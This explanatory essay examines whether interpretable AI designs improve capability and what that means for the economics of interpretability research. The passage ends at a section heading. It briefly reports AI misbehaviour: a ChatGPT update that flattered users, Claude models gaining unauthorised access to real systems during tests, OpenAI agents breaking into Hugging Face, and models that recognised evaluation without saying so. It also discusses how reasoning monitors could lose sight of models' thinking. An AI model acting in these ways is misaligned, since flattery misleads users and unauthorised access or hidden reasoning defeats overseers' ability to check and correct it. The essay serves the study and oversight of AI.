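# When legibility improves AI capability, and what that does to the incentives for interpretability research

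## What legibility is and how it could affect capability

An artificial neural network learns its task from examples, and usually nobody can say how the resulting system works. Legibility is the degree to which a person can, with reasonable effort, correctly say what such a system or a part of it computes, and use that knowledge to predict its behaviour. Interpretability research aims to make AI systems legible, either by analysing trained networks or by building networks that are easier to read. Capability is how well a system performs its tasks. Researchers measure it as a benchmark score or as loss (a number for how wrong the predictions are, so lower is better) for a stated amount of computing power, or compute.

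Some legible AI designs have matched or beaten opaque ones. People usually expect legibility to reduce capability, because a network confined to forms that people can follow has fewer ways to solve its task, so it should do worse or need more compute to do as well. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) says that developers often treat interpretability as a tax on capability, and disputes that premise. If legible designs regularly matched or beat opaque ones, developers would have a commercial reason to build them, and interpretability research might speed up AI progress as well as make it safer.

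Legibility also depends on the reader. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) defines it relative to a user with a given vocabulary and limited time to reason. For example, a rule with a thousand conditions can be precise but still useless to the person who has to follow it.

### Neurons, features and circuits

A neural network computes its output through many steps of simple arithmetic. Numbers representing the input, such as pixels or pieces of words, pass through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the results and applies a simple rule to the sum, such as replacing a negative value with zero. A large language model has billions of weights, and training adjusts them until the outputs fit the examples. The weights then stay fixed, while the activations, which are the values the neurons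 put out, change with every input.

Neural networks are hard to read partly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, proper names and bits of programming languages. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and because of them they look for features instead. A feature is a pattern of activation, often spread over many neurons, that corresponds to one concept and shifts the model's behaviour in the expected direction when someone strengthens or suppresses it. A circuit is a set of connected components or features that together carry out one computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the well-known example of a pair of attention heads (components that move information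 between positions in a text) that together let a language model pick up a pattern from its prompt and continue it.

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in a network small enough to understand completely, which had to fit five features of differing importance into two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept only the two most important ones, at right angles to each other. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. Overlapping directions cause interference, in which an active feature also registers faintly as its neighbours. Rare features seldom occur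 together, so the interference causes little error. A space with many dimensions has far more room for superposition, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Superposition is probably the best reason to expect legibility to reduce capability. A network that packs its features together can represent more of them with the same neurons, so requiring one concept per neuron limits how much it can represent. But superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress, and polysemantic neurons can appear even in networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own.

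### Reading a trained network, or building a readable one

A common tool for pulling packed features apart is the sparse autoencoder, a second and much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns a list of activations h into a far longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero. Its decoder D then rebuilds h from z. Training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

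where the first term measures the error of the reconstruction, the second grows with the total size of the entries in z, and λ sets the balance between them. Each entry of z is a candidate feature, and researchers name it by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly.

A sparse autoencoder never reconstructs a model's activations exactly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which researchers inserted a sparse autoencoder with 16 million entries into GPT-4, so that the rest of the model had to work from the reconstruction. The loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. The reconstruction evidently left out much of what GPT-4 computes.

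That gap is a problem of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches the computation that produced the output. An explanation can predict a model's outputs accurately and still be unfaithful. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal record and never uses race. Both inputs correlate with race in the available data, so an explanation that refers to race could reproduce most of the predictions while describing a computation the model doesn't perform. Probes, which are small classifiers that read a property off a model's activations, have a related weakness because a successful probe shows that the information is present but not whether the model uses it.

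Instead of analyzing a model after training, designers can build legibility in through the architecture or the training objective. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, propose a sensible test for built-in legibility: the readable parts must be used to compute the output, so that changing them changes the output. The oldest designs of this kind are additive models, which predict with a sum of separate curves, one for each input variable: f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …. Plotting the curves shows how the model uses variables such as age or income. For language models, designers have tried transformers in which most weights are zero, and concept bottlenecks, which force each prediction through a layer of named variables.

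### Three links between legibility and capability

When a legible model performs well, its legibility may or may not have contributed. Three causal explanations fit that result, and their consequences are quite different.

In what could be called the constraint route, the legibility constraint itself improves learning. Suppose a hospital wants to predict readmissions from three hundred records with fifty measurements each. An unrestricted model will fit chance patterns in the sample. A model limited to five measurements has less opportunity to do so, and may well predict better for new patients. Clean examples among neural networks are harder to find. *XNNTab* (2025) describes a network for tabular data that contains a sparse autoencoder. On one dataset, the network outscored every other model in the comparison, but the other models' scores came from papers that used different training procedures,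 so it is hard to attribute the result to the constraint.

In the by-product route, engineers change a network to improve its performance, and the change happens to make the network easier to understand. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, contain blocks that spread the activations over many more neurons before compressing them again. The extra width gives the model capacity, and Barez and colleagues mention recent findings that it also makes the representations in those blocks easier to interpret.

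In the insight route, people use what they learn from understanding one model to build a better one. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results and discuss them with the power engineers helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. Accuracy improved significantly after the team reprocessed the data.

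Only the constraint route gives a developer who cares solely about performance per dollar a reason to prefer legible models. If it holds, the developer will choose the legible model without any persuasion and keep making models more legible for as long as the gains continue. Under the by-product route, the developer gets some legibility at no extra cost but has no reason to spend money on more, or to keep it when the next improvement happens to be opaque. Under the insight route, the developer has a reason to fund interpretability research but not to choose a legible model. The corrected grid data, for example, would presumably have helped an opaque model too. A company could therefore employ a large interpretability team and never release a legible system.

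### The compute ratio

A small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in compute, so it helps to convert differences in loss into a compute ratio. This is the compute that a legible model needs divided by the compute that an opaque model needs for the same performance. A ratio above 1 means the legible model needs more compute, and a ratio below 1 means it needs less.

For language models, loss tends to fall with compute C along a curve of the form

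L = E + A·C^(−α)

where E is the loss that no amount of compute removes, A sets the size of the part that compute can reduce, and α says how quickly that part shrinks. Suppose a legible design has the same E and α, but an A that is larger by a fraction δ. It reaches the opaque model's loss when

(1+δ)·A·C_legible^(−α) = A·C_opaque^(−α)

and solving for the ratio gives

C_legible / C_opaque = (1+δ)^(1/α).

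If δ = 1% and, for illustration, α = 0.05, the ratio is 1.01²⁰, or about 1.22. Offsetting a 1% handicap in the reducible loss therefore takes about 22% more compute, which would add $22 million to a $100 million training run. At δ = 5% the ratio is 2.65, and at 10% it is 6.7. Conversely, a legible design whose A was 1% smaller would need only 82% of the compute. These figures are sensitive to α. With α = 0.1, offsetting a 1% handicap takes only about 10% more compute.

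In the GPT-4 experiment, if we treat the model with the sparse autoencoder inside it as a legible substitute for the original, its compute ratio is about ten. At α = 0.05, its reducible loss is then only 12% larger than the original's.

With equal α, the ratio is the same at every scale, so legibility carries a constant proportional penalty. If α is smaller for the legible design, the ratio grows with compute, and experiments on small models will understate the penalty at the frontier. When developers want legibility for safety, this penalty is an example of an alignment tax, the extra resources or lost performance involved in making a system safe. The tax is negative if the safer system also performs better.

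### The older debate about accuracy

The debate over whether legibility reduces capability is older than language models. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman described an "Occam dilemma", in which accurate prediction generally required methods more complex than simple, interpretable functions. DARPA, the US military's research agency, later illustrated the trade-off with a chart that shows accuracy falling smoothly as explainability rises. Rudin pointed out that the chart was not based on data and that its axes had no units.

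Rudin argued that the trade-off is often a myth for structured data (tables whose columns have a natural meaning). On such data, deep networks and boosted trees (large collections of decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it) often do no better than a short list of rules. One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a proprietary tool with more than 130 inputs that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. A list of three rules about age and number of past crimes is equally accurate.

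Breiman observed that many datasets have many different models with nearly the same error, which he called the Rashomon effect. The Rashomon set is all models whose loss is within some small margin of the best. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) and *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) use this idea to argue that simple models can be accurate. The argument assumes that every complex function has a simple function within a certain distance of it. If the Rashomon set has room for several separate balls of that radius, each ball contains a simple model that is also accurate. The larger the set, the more simple models it holds. To check whether the set is large, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests running many unrelated algorithms on the problem. If they all perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large.

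This effect may not carry over well to modern AI. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, attributes it to noise, meaning outcomes that the inputs do not fully determine, and concedes that it may be weaker where there is little noise. On this account, vision and language have little noise, and complex networks dominate in both. Language is arguably noisy, since a sentence can continue in many ways, and the E in the scaling formula stands for this kind of randomness. But the argument also needs a simple class of functions that comes close to the complex one, and nobody has found such a class for English.

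Later comparisons on tabular data mostly support Rudin. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer et al., 2024) tested newer additive models, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi et al., 2026) describes the results as strong evidence against a trade-off. The 2026 paper also compared 16 legible methods with one another on 216 datasets. Methods that search explicitly for sparse structure took much longer to train, a different kind of "interpretability tax" from lower accuracy. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes an earlier comparison on 16 pharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models won by a limited margin.

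The complication is that the opaque competition has improved. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, compared many methods on four collections of classification datasets, 386 evaluations in all, with at most 1,600 training rows each. These are some of their mean accuracies, in per cent:

| Method | CC-18 | TabArena-Lite | TALENT | BeyondArena |
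|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 (opaque foundation model) | 87.2 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 83.9 |
| CatBoost (opaque boosted trees) | 84.9 | 86.6 | 79.9 | 82.4 |
| Explainable boosting machine (legible, additive) | 84.0 | 86.5 | 77.9 | 82.5 |
| TICL³ (legible final rule) | 85.6 | 87.7 | 81.7 | 83.3 |

The additive model trails boosted trees by two points on TALENT and about one on CC-18, and is practically level with them on the other two collections (0.1 points behind on TabArena-Lite, 0.1 ahead on BeyondArena), much as Rudin would predict. It trails TabICLv2, a large network trained in advance to handle new tables, by between 1.4 and 5.1 points. TICL³, the new design in the study, closes most of that gap, trailing TabICLv2 by 1.1 points on average, and makes each prediction with a linear formula that a user can inspect. But the legible formula depends on an opaque network, because TICL³ fits it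 to TabICLv2's predictions on examples selected using TabICLv2's internal representations. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that a variable with a coefficient of zero may still influence the result through that selection.

How much performance a legible model appears to lose also depends on which model it is compared with. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) presents KernelICL, which predicts with a weighted average of known cases and shows the weights. On 55 datasets it came within 0.12 points of an opaque model with the same kind of internals and the same fine-tuning. In tests by Eisenberg and colleagues, one version of KernelICL trailed the stronger TabICLv2 by 0.5 to 4.6 points. Comparison with a matched model isolates the effect of the legibility constraint, but users need a comparison with the best available model to see how much performance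 they would give up in practice.

### Four views

People who accept much of this evidence still disagree about what follows for interpretability research. Some think it can pay for itself, because legible designs, or insights from studying models, will save developers enough money that they adopt them unprompted. Others expect the same gains but worry that the research will advance AI capabilities, possibly faster than it improves safety. Another worry is that developers who are rewarded for legibility may produce systems that score well on measures of it but whose explanations don't show what the systems compute. Sceptics answer that legibility is still far too expensive at the frontier for any of this to matter.

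## The view that interpretability can pay for itself

The most optimistic view of the economics of interpretability research is that it will not need a subsidy. A developer who can see what a model is learning can find faults sooner, correct them more precisely and waste less money on training runs that go wrong. The savings then pay for more research, and the tools that companies build for profit also improve safety. This view depends mostly on the insight route, in which understanding one model helps people build a better one, so it could be right even if legible designs never outperform opaque ones.

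### Debugging a model like a program

In Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025), Eric Ho compares language models with ordinary software. Ho runs Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools. Programmers expect to be able to understand, edit and debug an application, and if it crashes, they can usually find out which step failed. Developers get no error message when a language model misbehaves, so they change the training data, retrain the model and hope that this fixes the problem.

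Ho's main example is an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users extravagantly and encourage impulsive behaviour. OpenAI recognised the problem only when users reported it. Expert testers had felt before the release that something was "off", but OpenAI had no good way to investigate such a vague impression. Ho thinks interpretability tools might have let researchers compare the model's internals before and after the update and trace the testers' unease to a particular change.

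Legibility could also open new markets. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, argues that opacity keeps AI out of many high-stakes financial and safety-critical settings, because developers can't fully set the limits of a model's behaviour and a few mistakes could be very harmful. If he is right, a legible model can earn more than an opaque one with identical benchmark scores. But it's hard to say how much of this market depends on legibility. Customers sometimes settle for testing and human review, and US courts adopted the risk-assessment tool COMPAS although its formula is a trade secret.

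Another possible source of profit is distillation, in which developers train a small, cheap model to imitate a large one. Ho expects interpretability to make distillation more efficient and to let developers pass on only the behaviour they want. Legible models might also be easier to distil. If a model's parts have separate jobs and connect in consistent ways, another network may learn from it more easily, just as a new programmer can more easily extend a well-organised program.

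The savings could be large, because companies pay to run a popular model for as long as people use it. A legible model with a compute ratio of 1.22 would cost $22 million more to train than a $100 million model. If its distilled versions cost 5% less to run at the same quality, the developer would recover the $22 million over the first $440 million of running costs. But the 5% is made up for the example, and an internal structure that suits another network may still be unreadable to a person.

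### Choosing what a model learns

The most detailed version of the commercial case is Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, a February 2026 essay by the company's chief scientist, Tom McGrath. McGrath describes current training as expensive guesswork. Developers train a model, evaluate it, adjust the data or the objective, and try again, and they find out only afterwards what the model learned. Under what he calls intentional design, they would inspect each lesson as the model learns it and decide whether to keep it.

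The method starts with the gradient, which shows how small changes inside the network would affect its loss on a training example. Ordinary training applies the whole resulting update. In McGrath's example, the model trains on many texts in which it does simple arithmetic while talking like a pirate. It gets better at arithmetic, but it also talks like a pirate all the time.

To separate the two lessons, Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder and gives each of its features i a score:

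sᵢ = (1/T) Σₜ zᵢ(t) · ⟨dᵢ, g(t)⟩

Here T is the number of positions in the text, zᵢ(t) is how active the feature is at position t, dᵢ is the feature's direction in the model's activation space, and g(t) is the gradient with respect to the activations. The inner product ⟨dᵢ, g(t)⟩ is large when the gradient lies along the feature's direction, so a feature gets a large positive or negative score if it is active in the text and the update pushes on it. Software has already labeled each feature in plain English, so the scores can be read as a list of what the example would teach. For the pirate text, the list also includes unintended lessons, such as starting sentences with "So" and using encouraging language.

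McGrath says that rejecting the pirate lesson by deleting its direction from the gradient eventually fails, because the text still rewards the model for predicting pirate words and the model learns another way to represent them. Goodfire instead looks for methods that don't work against what the data rewards, and McGrath names preventative steering as one inspiration. In preventative steering, researchers add the direction for the unwanted trait to the model's activations during training. The model then already produces pirate speech, so training puts little pressure on its weights to learn it. When the researchers remove the added direction, most of the pirate speech should disappear.

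With a labelled list and a way to select from it, a developer could turn the comment "I wish you would stop talking like a pirate" into a change in the model's weights. Conventional training with rewards would reduce that comment to a single score and lose most of its information. McGrath also imagines a language model that checks every update against a written set of principles and selects what the trained model should learn.

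People who know the history of AI may suspect that this repeats an old mistake, because methods that exploit more computation have tended to beat methods in which researchers write their own knowledge into the system. McGrath replies that Goodfire wants people to choose which lessons a network learns from the data, not to write the network by hand. The network would still learn how to represent those lessons.

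The money intentional design saves a developer is the difference between its cost and the cost of making better data. McGrath concedes that there are other ways to deal with the pirate problem, such as generating arithmetic texts without pirate speech. The claimed advantage of intentional design is that it needs no extra data and works on each example during training. McGrath also accepts that any tool used during training has to be worth the compute it uses.

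The tools also have to be good enough. The GPT-4 experiment showed that a sparse autoencoder can leave out much of what a model computes, so its labelled features may miss a lot of what the model learns from an update. The features may also change meaning during training, making their labels out of date. McGrath calls this perhaps the hardest problem and says that current techniques can shape only relatively simple behaviour. But in an early result from Goodfire, training guided by interpretability halved a language model's hallucinations.

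The essay's most important claim for incentives is probably that intentional design makes progress in interpretability measurable. Machine learning advances quickly when researchers have a number to improve, but McGrath finds most proposed interpretability benchmarks unconvincing because they measure proxies with no clear connection to outcomes that matter. Intentional design directly tests whether interpretability tools help training produce the desired result. A company can see what it gets for its money, and each small improvement in the tools makes the product slightly better.

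However, the test measures control, and a developer can control a model's behavior without understanding it correctly. Suppose a feature labelled "pirate speech" responds to informal language in general. Suppressing it would remove the pirate speech and pass the test, but it would also make the model more formal with all users, which the developer would notice only by testing for it. A company that wants a better product may accept that, but anyone who relies on the label to predict what the model will do in an unfamiliar situation could be wrong.

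Intentional design would also give developers a reason to want legible models, because they can select only among lessons they can identify. They might then pay for a language model such as Steerling-8B, which is built around named concepts.

### Negative alignment taxes and windfalls

Writing about AI safety expresses a more general version of this hope, for a negative alignment tax. Early results were mixed. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model that learned from human feedback to follow instructions, its scores fell on some standard tests. OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training data back in. Similar training raised some other models' scores on several benchmarks.

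*The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that safety may improve capable systems, though researchers had long assumed it would hold them back. It also reports a survey of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers. About 70% disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that might also advance capabilities, and about 65% disagreed that the two goals are mutually exclusive. The survey shows that many researchers would welcome work that serves both goals, but not how much of that work companies would find profitable.

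A related term, "alignment windfall", refers to a strategy that serves the public good in the long term and benefits a company in the short term. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* assumes that AI companies choose what serves them best given the alignment taxes and windfalls they know about. Outsiders can therefore change what companies do by altering the costs and benefits, for instance through regulation, or by finding and publicising a windfall, which requires neither a law nor an appeal to conscience.

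If windfalls exist, even companies that compete hard may have missed them because hardly anyone has looked. Ho guessed in 2025 that the world had fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers. The benefits may also take too long to arrive. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* defines a tax by its effect on a company's profits over the next 3 to 12 months. Under that definition, a decade of basic research into how networks compute counts as a tax even if it eventually becomes very profitable, unlike a debugging tool that saves money within a year.

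### What investors and developers have paid for

Investors have put substantial money into the idea. In February 2026, Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced that the company had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. B Capital led the round, which included Salesforce Ventures, Lightspeed Venture Partners and Eric Schmidt. Goodfire sells a platform for examining models, changing their behaviour and monitoring them in use. It also helps scientists extract knowledge from models. Goodfire and Prima Mente, a company that had built a model of epigenetic data, identified a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease.

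The valuation reflects investors' hopes, and Goodfire's announcement gives no revenue figures or estimate of what its customers save. A drug company might also pay for a new biomarker whether or not interpretability makes models cheaper to train, so income from the scientific work wouldn't necessarily show that it does.

OpenAI's interest suggests that at least one leading developer saw a great deal of value in Goodfire. In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying the company for at least four times its February valuation. OpenAI leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke to Goodfire several times. Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial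 AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Goodfire reportedly declined to sell because it thought it could be more valuable without a sale, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

The talks took place while OpenAI's staff were trying to work out how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company that summer, which makes the $5 billion price harder to interpret. A developer may buy interpretability because it expects cheaper training and better products, and that demand should grow with its sales. It may also buy because it needs to explain a serious failure, and that demand could fade after a year or two without another one. The price could reflect either motive, or a wish to own the company before a competitor did.

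On November 16, 2026, the two companies agreed on a smaller arrangement. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, including Goodfire, that would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Goodfire's researchers will monitor training runs, debug them and work on alignment. In the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz welcomed the help but thought it looked a lot like contract work.

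Two of the other assessors have terms closer to an auditor's. Six people from Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, will spend four months at OpenAI. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details from its reports, but not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week independent review of how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception, with findings for both the company and the public.

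### The laboratories change their priorities

Two of the best-known interpretability teams have moved towards work with quicker results. In December 2025, Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and others at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It would instead work on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well and where its skills give it an advantage, and it would measure progress with experiments. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that one influence was an Anthropic study that used interpretability to investigate whether a Claude model had detected that it was being tested.

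Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team used to focus on decomposing models completely into understandable components, but now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey's reasons have little to do with cheaper training. Developers have relied on models' written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but this may stop working as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Safety incidents have also created work for interpretability researchers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases,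 reported that July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Investigators wanted to know what the models were "thinking" when they acted, which is a natural question for interpretability researchers.

These changes show that companies now have practical uses for interpretability. They are weaker evidence that it makes money, because companies also pay for safety research to reassure employees, comply with regulation and make stricter regulation less likely.

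Some critics think that pragmatic interpretability abandons the reason for having the field. Studying a model's internals takes time and compute that methods based only on its outputs don't require. If both are judged on the same measure, interpretability often loses, and the projects that survive are those that improved results on it, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. The critics would rather researchers commit openly either to understanding models or to improving a result by whatever method works best.

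Natural language autoencoders illustrate the dispute. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool picked up cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. Agents equipped with the tool also did better than the alternatives at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. Yet the training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, and nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of a description. The describing model could, in principle, report thoughts that the activation does not contain.

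Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their case studies with independent methods, which is sensible for important findings. It also supports the critics, because pragmatic tools produce leads, and researchers still need a more reliable way of understanding the model to decide which leads to believe.

### What buyers want and what safety needs

The main gap in the commercial case is that buyers pay for editing and debugging, while safety may depend on checks that earn the developer nothing. Developers debug faults that customers notice or benchmarks reveal, but the more dangerous faults may be those that improve benchmark scores or that a model conceals. Somebody has to look for these faults in a product that seems to work, preferably somebody who doesn't profit from its launch.

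An example with invented numbers shows how a project's value to a developer can differ from its value to society. A developer is considering two projects, each costing $20 million a year. The first is a debugging tool. The developer spends $200 million a year retraining models to correct faults, and the tool would cut that by 15%. The second is an outside team that searches for concealed misbehaviour, which would lower the yearly chance of a serious incident from 3% to 2%. Such an incident would do $10 billion of damage, of which the developer would bear $500 million in fines, repairs and lost customers.

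| | Debugging tool | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per year | $20 million | $20 million |
| Expected benefit to the developer | $30 million | $5 million |
| Developer's net gain | $10 million | −$15 million |
| Expected benefit to everyone, developer included | $30 million | $100 million |

A developer that cares only about profit funds the debugging tool and turns down the independent check, even though the check's benefit to society is five times its cost. It would fund the check only if it expected to bear at least $2 billion of the damage. The table probably overstates the check's appeal to the developer, because a fault found by the check may delay a launch, while a fault found by the debugging tool leads to a better product.

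Supporters of the commercial view can reply that the two projects share most of their costs. Both need software that records a model's activations, methods for interpreting them, and people who know how to use those methods. Suppose $16 million of the check's cost is for things the debugging project has already bought. The check then costs only $4 million extra, less than the $5 million it saves the developer, so even a selfish company would fund it. Something like this has happened at Anthropic, where a team that had spent years on basic research was available when incidents needed investigating.

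I think this is the best reply to the objection, but it works less well the more independent the check has to be. Outside assessors can't simply borrow the developer's staff. They may not be able to rely on its tools either, because a model trained with a tool may have learned to pass its checks. McGrath recognises the problem and suggests using some interpretability tools for training and different ones for testing. That may work, but the testing tools would then need separate funding.

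Incidents could close some of the gap by making developers bear more of the damage, or at least fear that they will. But they are an unreliable source of funding, because the money arrives after the harm and tends to go towards explaining the last failure. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only finished models could not have caught the break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. If that is right, outsiders need access while developers are still training a model, before anyone knows whether an incident will happen.

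Developers could also promise to pay for independent checks, or governments could require such checks. In September 2026, the heads of leading AI companies promised to give outside evaluators access like that of an employee. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends that such assessments run continuously, that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and that they have a clear way to escalate serious concerns. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the assessments may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Under a voluntary promise, the developer controls all three. A law could make independent checks a condition of doing business, which would give developers a commercial reason to want them done cheaply, but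 not necessarily well.

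## The view that interpretability speeds up AI capabilities

A tool that makes training cheaper also lets a developer train a stronger model for the same money. Supporters of the commercial case see this as a benefit, but others see it as a drawback because they think AI is already advancing faster than anyone can make it safe. Some people with this worry also want interpretability research to succeed.

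In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, guessed that interpretability research was not yet close to insights that would make AI much more capable. He wanted the field to grow, but he expected that if it became successful enough to matter, it would find serious capability improvements "before it saves us", and that researchers would have to stop publishing freely before then. He proposed a network of people from different organisations who would share their findings and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. He also thought that people who want AI researchers to keep their insights private should worry about open capability research long before they worry about interpretability.

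The argument depends on three premises. First, aligning a model, or making it reliably pursue what people want, requires understanding it deeply enough to be able to improve it too. Second, anyone can use an insight once researchers publish it. Third, far more people are ready to use it to make AI more capable than to make AI safe. If all three are true, successful interpretability research could shorten the time left for safety work.

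### Whether understanding improves a model first

Soares defended the first premise at more length in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023). He expects the inside of a language model to be a mess of coincidences and hacks, which presumably make it inefficient and prone to errors. He thinks people who untangle the mess to direct the model will also remove many of those faults. He guesses that the first big capability gains will come before the first big alignment gains.

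That order is plausible because improving a model takes less knowledge than showing that it is safe. Suppose researchers can explain 30% of what a model computes. They may find a wasteful calculation in that 30% and remove it, so the model needs less compute to run. But they can't say that the model is safe, because the other 70% could include a dangerous goal.

A participant in an online discussion of sparse language models gave a similar warning about the middle of the process. Forcing a network into a form that suits people usually hurts its performance. If researchers instead discover the structure that the network has difficulty learning, and build it in, the network should become both easier to read and more capable. Developers would almost certainly adopt such a design, and for some time they may have much more capable models without enough insight to make them safe.

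How long that period lasts depends on how much understanding safety requires. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), by Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, includes the opinion of Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher. He thinks safety probably requires understanding language models well enough to write one by hand, in ordinary code and without any training, that performs about as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. He expects that much insight would carry a high risk of massive capability gains, because designers found current architectures largely by guesswork and have probably not come near the limits of their hardware and data.

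A commenter on the discussion applied the same test and concluded that "it's all one tech tree". In strategy games, a tech tree is a chart of which inventions a player needs before others become available. The commenter doubts that the theory of neural networks has separate branches for building powerful AI and controlling it, and compares it to quantum mechanics, which has no separate branches for bombs and reactors. The commenter also thinks controlling a powerful system is probably harder than building one, so anyone who solves alignment will have learned most of what they need to build strong AI.

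The nuclear comparison gives this argument only limited support. Bombs and reactors depend on the same physics, but much of what engineers have learned about control rods and containment buildings is of little use to a bomb maker. Safety and capabilities work on neural networks could likewise share a basic theory, while some specialised knowledge mostly helps with safety. The commenter accepts that some insights may help one side a bit more, but doubts that anyone could identify them in advance.

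One of the researchers who trained the sparse models disputes the first premise. He doubts that even a full understanding of a GPT model would make training much more compute-efficient, and thinks the same effort would achieve vastly more in ordinary capability research. In his view, efficiency and safety call for understanding at different levels of abstraction. Developers need to know how design choices affect the loss to save compute, whereas making a model safe requires knowing how it generalises to situations unlike its training examples.

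An example from the other side of the debate supports him. Shovelain and Mckernon (2023), in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, argue that understanding models makes them easier to improve, and cite DeepMind's Chinchilla. DeepMind's researchers found a new pattern in how a language model's size should grow with the available compute, and used it to train Chinchilla, which beat its competitors. They found the pattern by comparing the results of many training runs, and it doesn't reveal what a particular model computes. Chinchilla therefore shows that understanding can improve capability a lot without making any model more legible.

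The reply is weaker when safety researchers do the decoding. Capability researchers may have no reason to spend years decoding a model for efficiency, but they can still use what safety researchers find when they decode it for other reasons. The levels could also turn out to be closer than he expects. The participant who warned about the midpoint imagined, as an optimistic extreme, that a decoded GPT-4 would divide cleanly into a world model, a planner and a slot for goals. Developers could then enlarge the world model and choose the goals, improving both capability and control. He thought this was almost certainly too much to hope for.

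Most capability advances so far have come from high-level ideas and trial and error, as Hobbhahn and Chan acknowledge, which also gives some support to people who doubt that interpretability speeds up capabilities. But Hobbhahn and Chan suspect that interpretability has contributed little because its tools are still poor, and that it could contribute more as the tools improve. Trial and error also becomes more expensive as models grow, a point that came up in a conversation with Oliver Habryka, who has been active in the publication debate. Developers who can afford fewer experiments would have more reason to study the internals of the models they already have.

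### Who gains from publication

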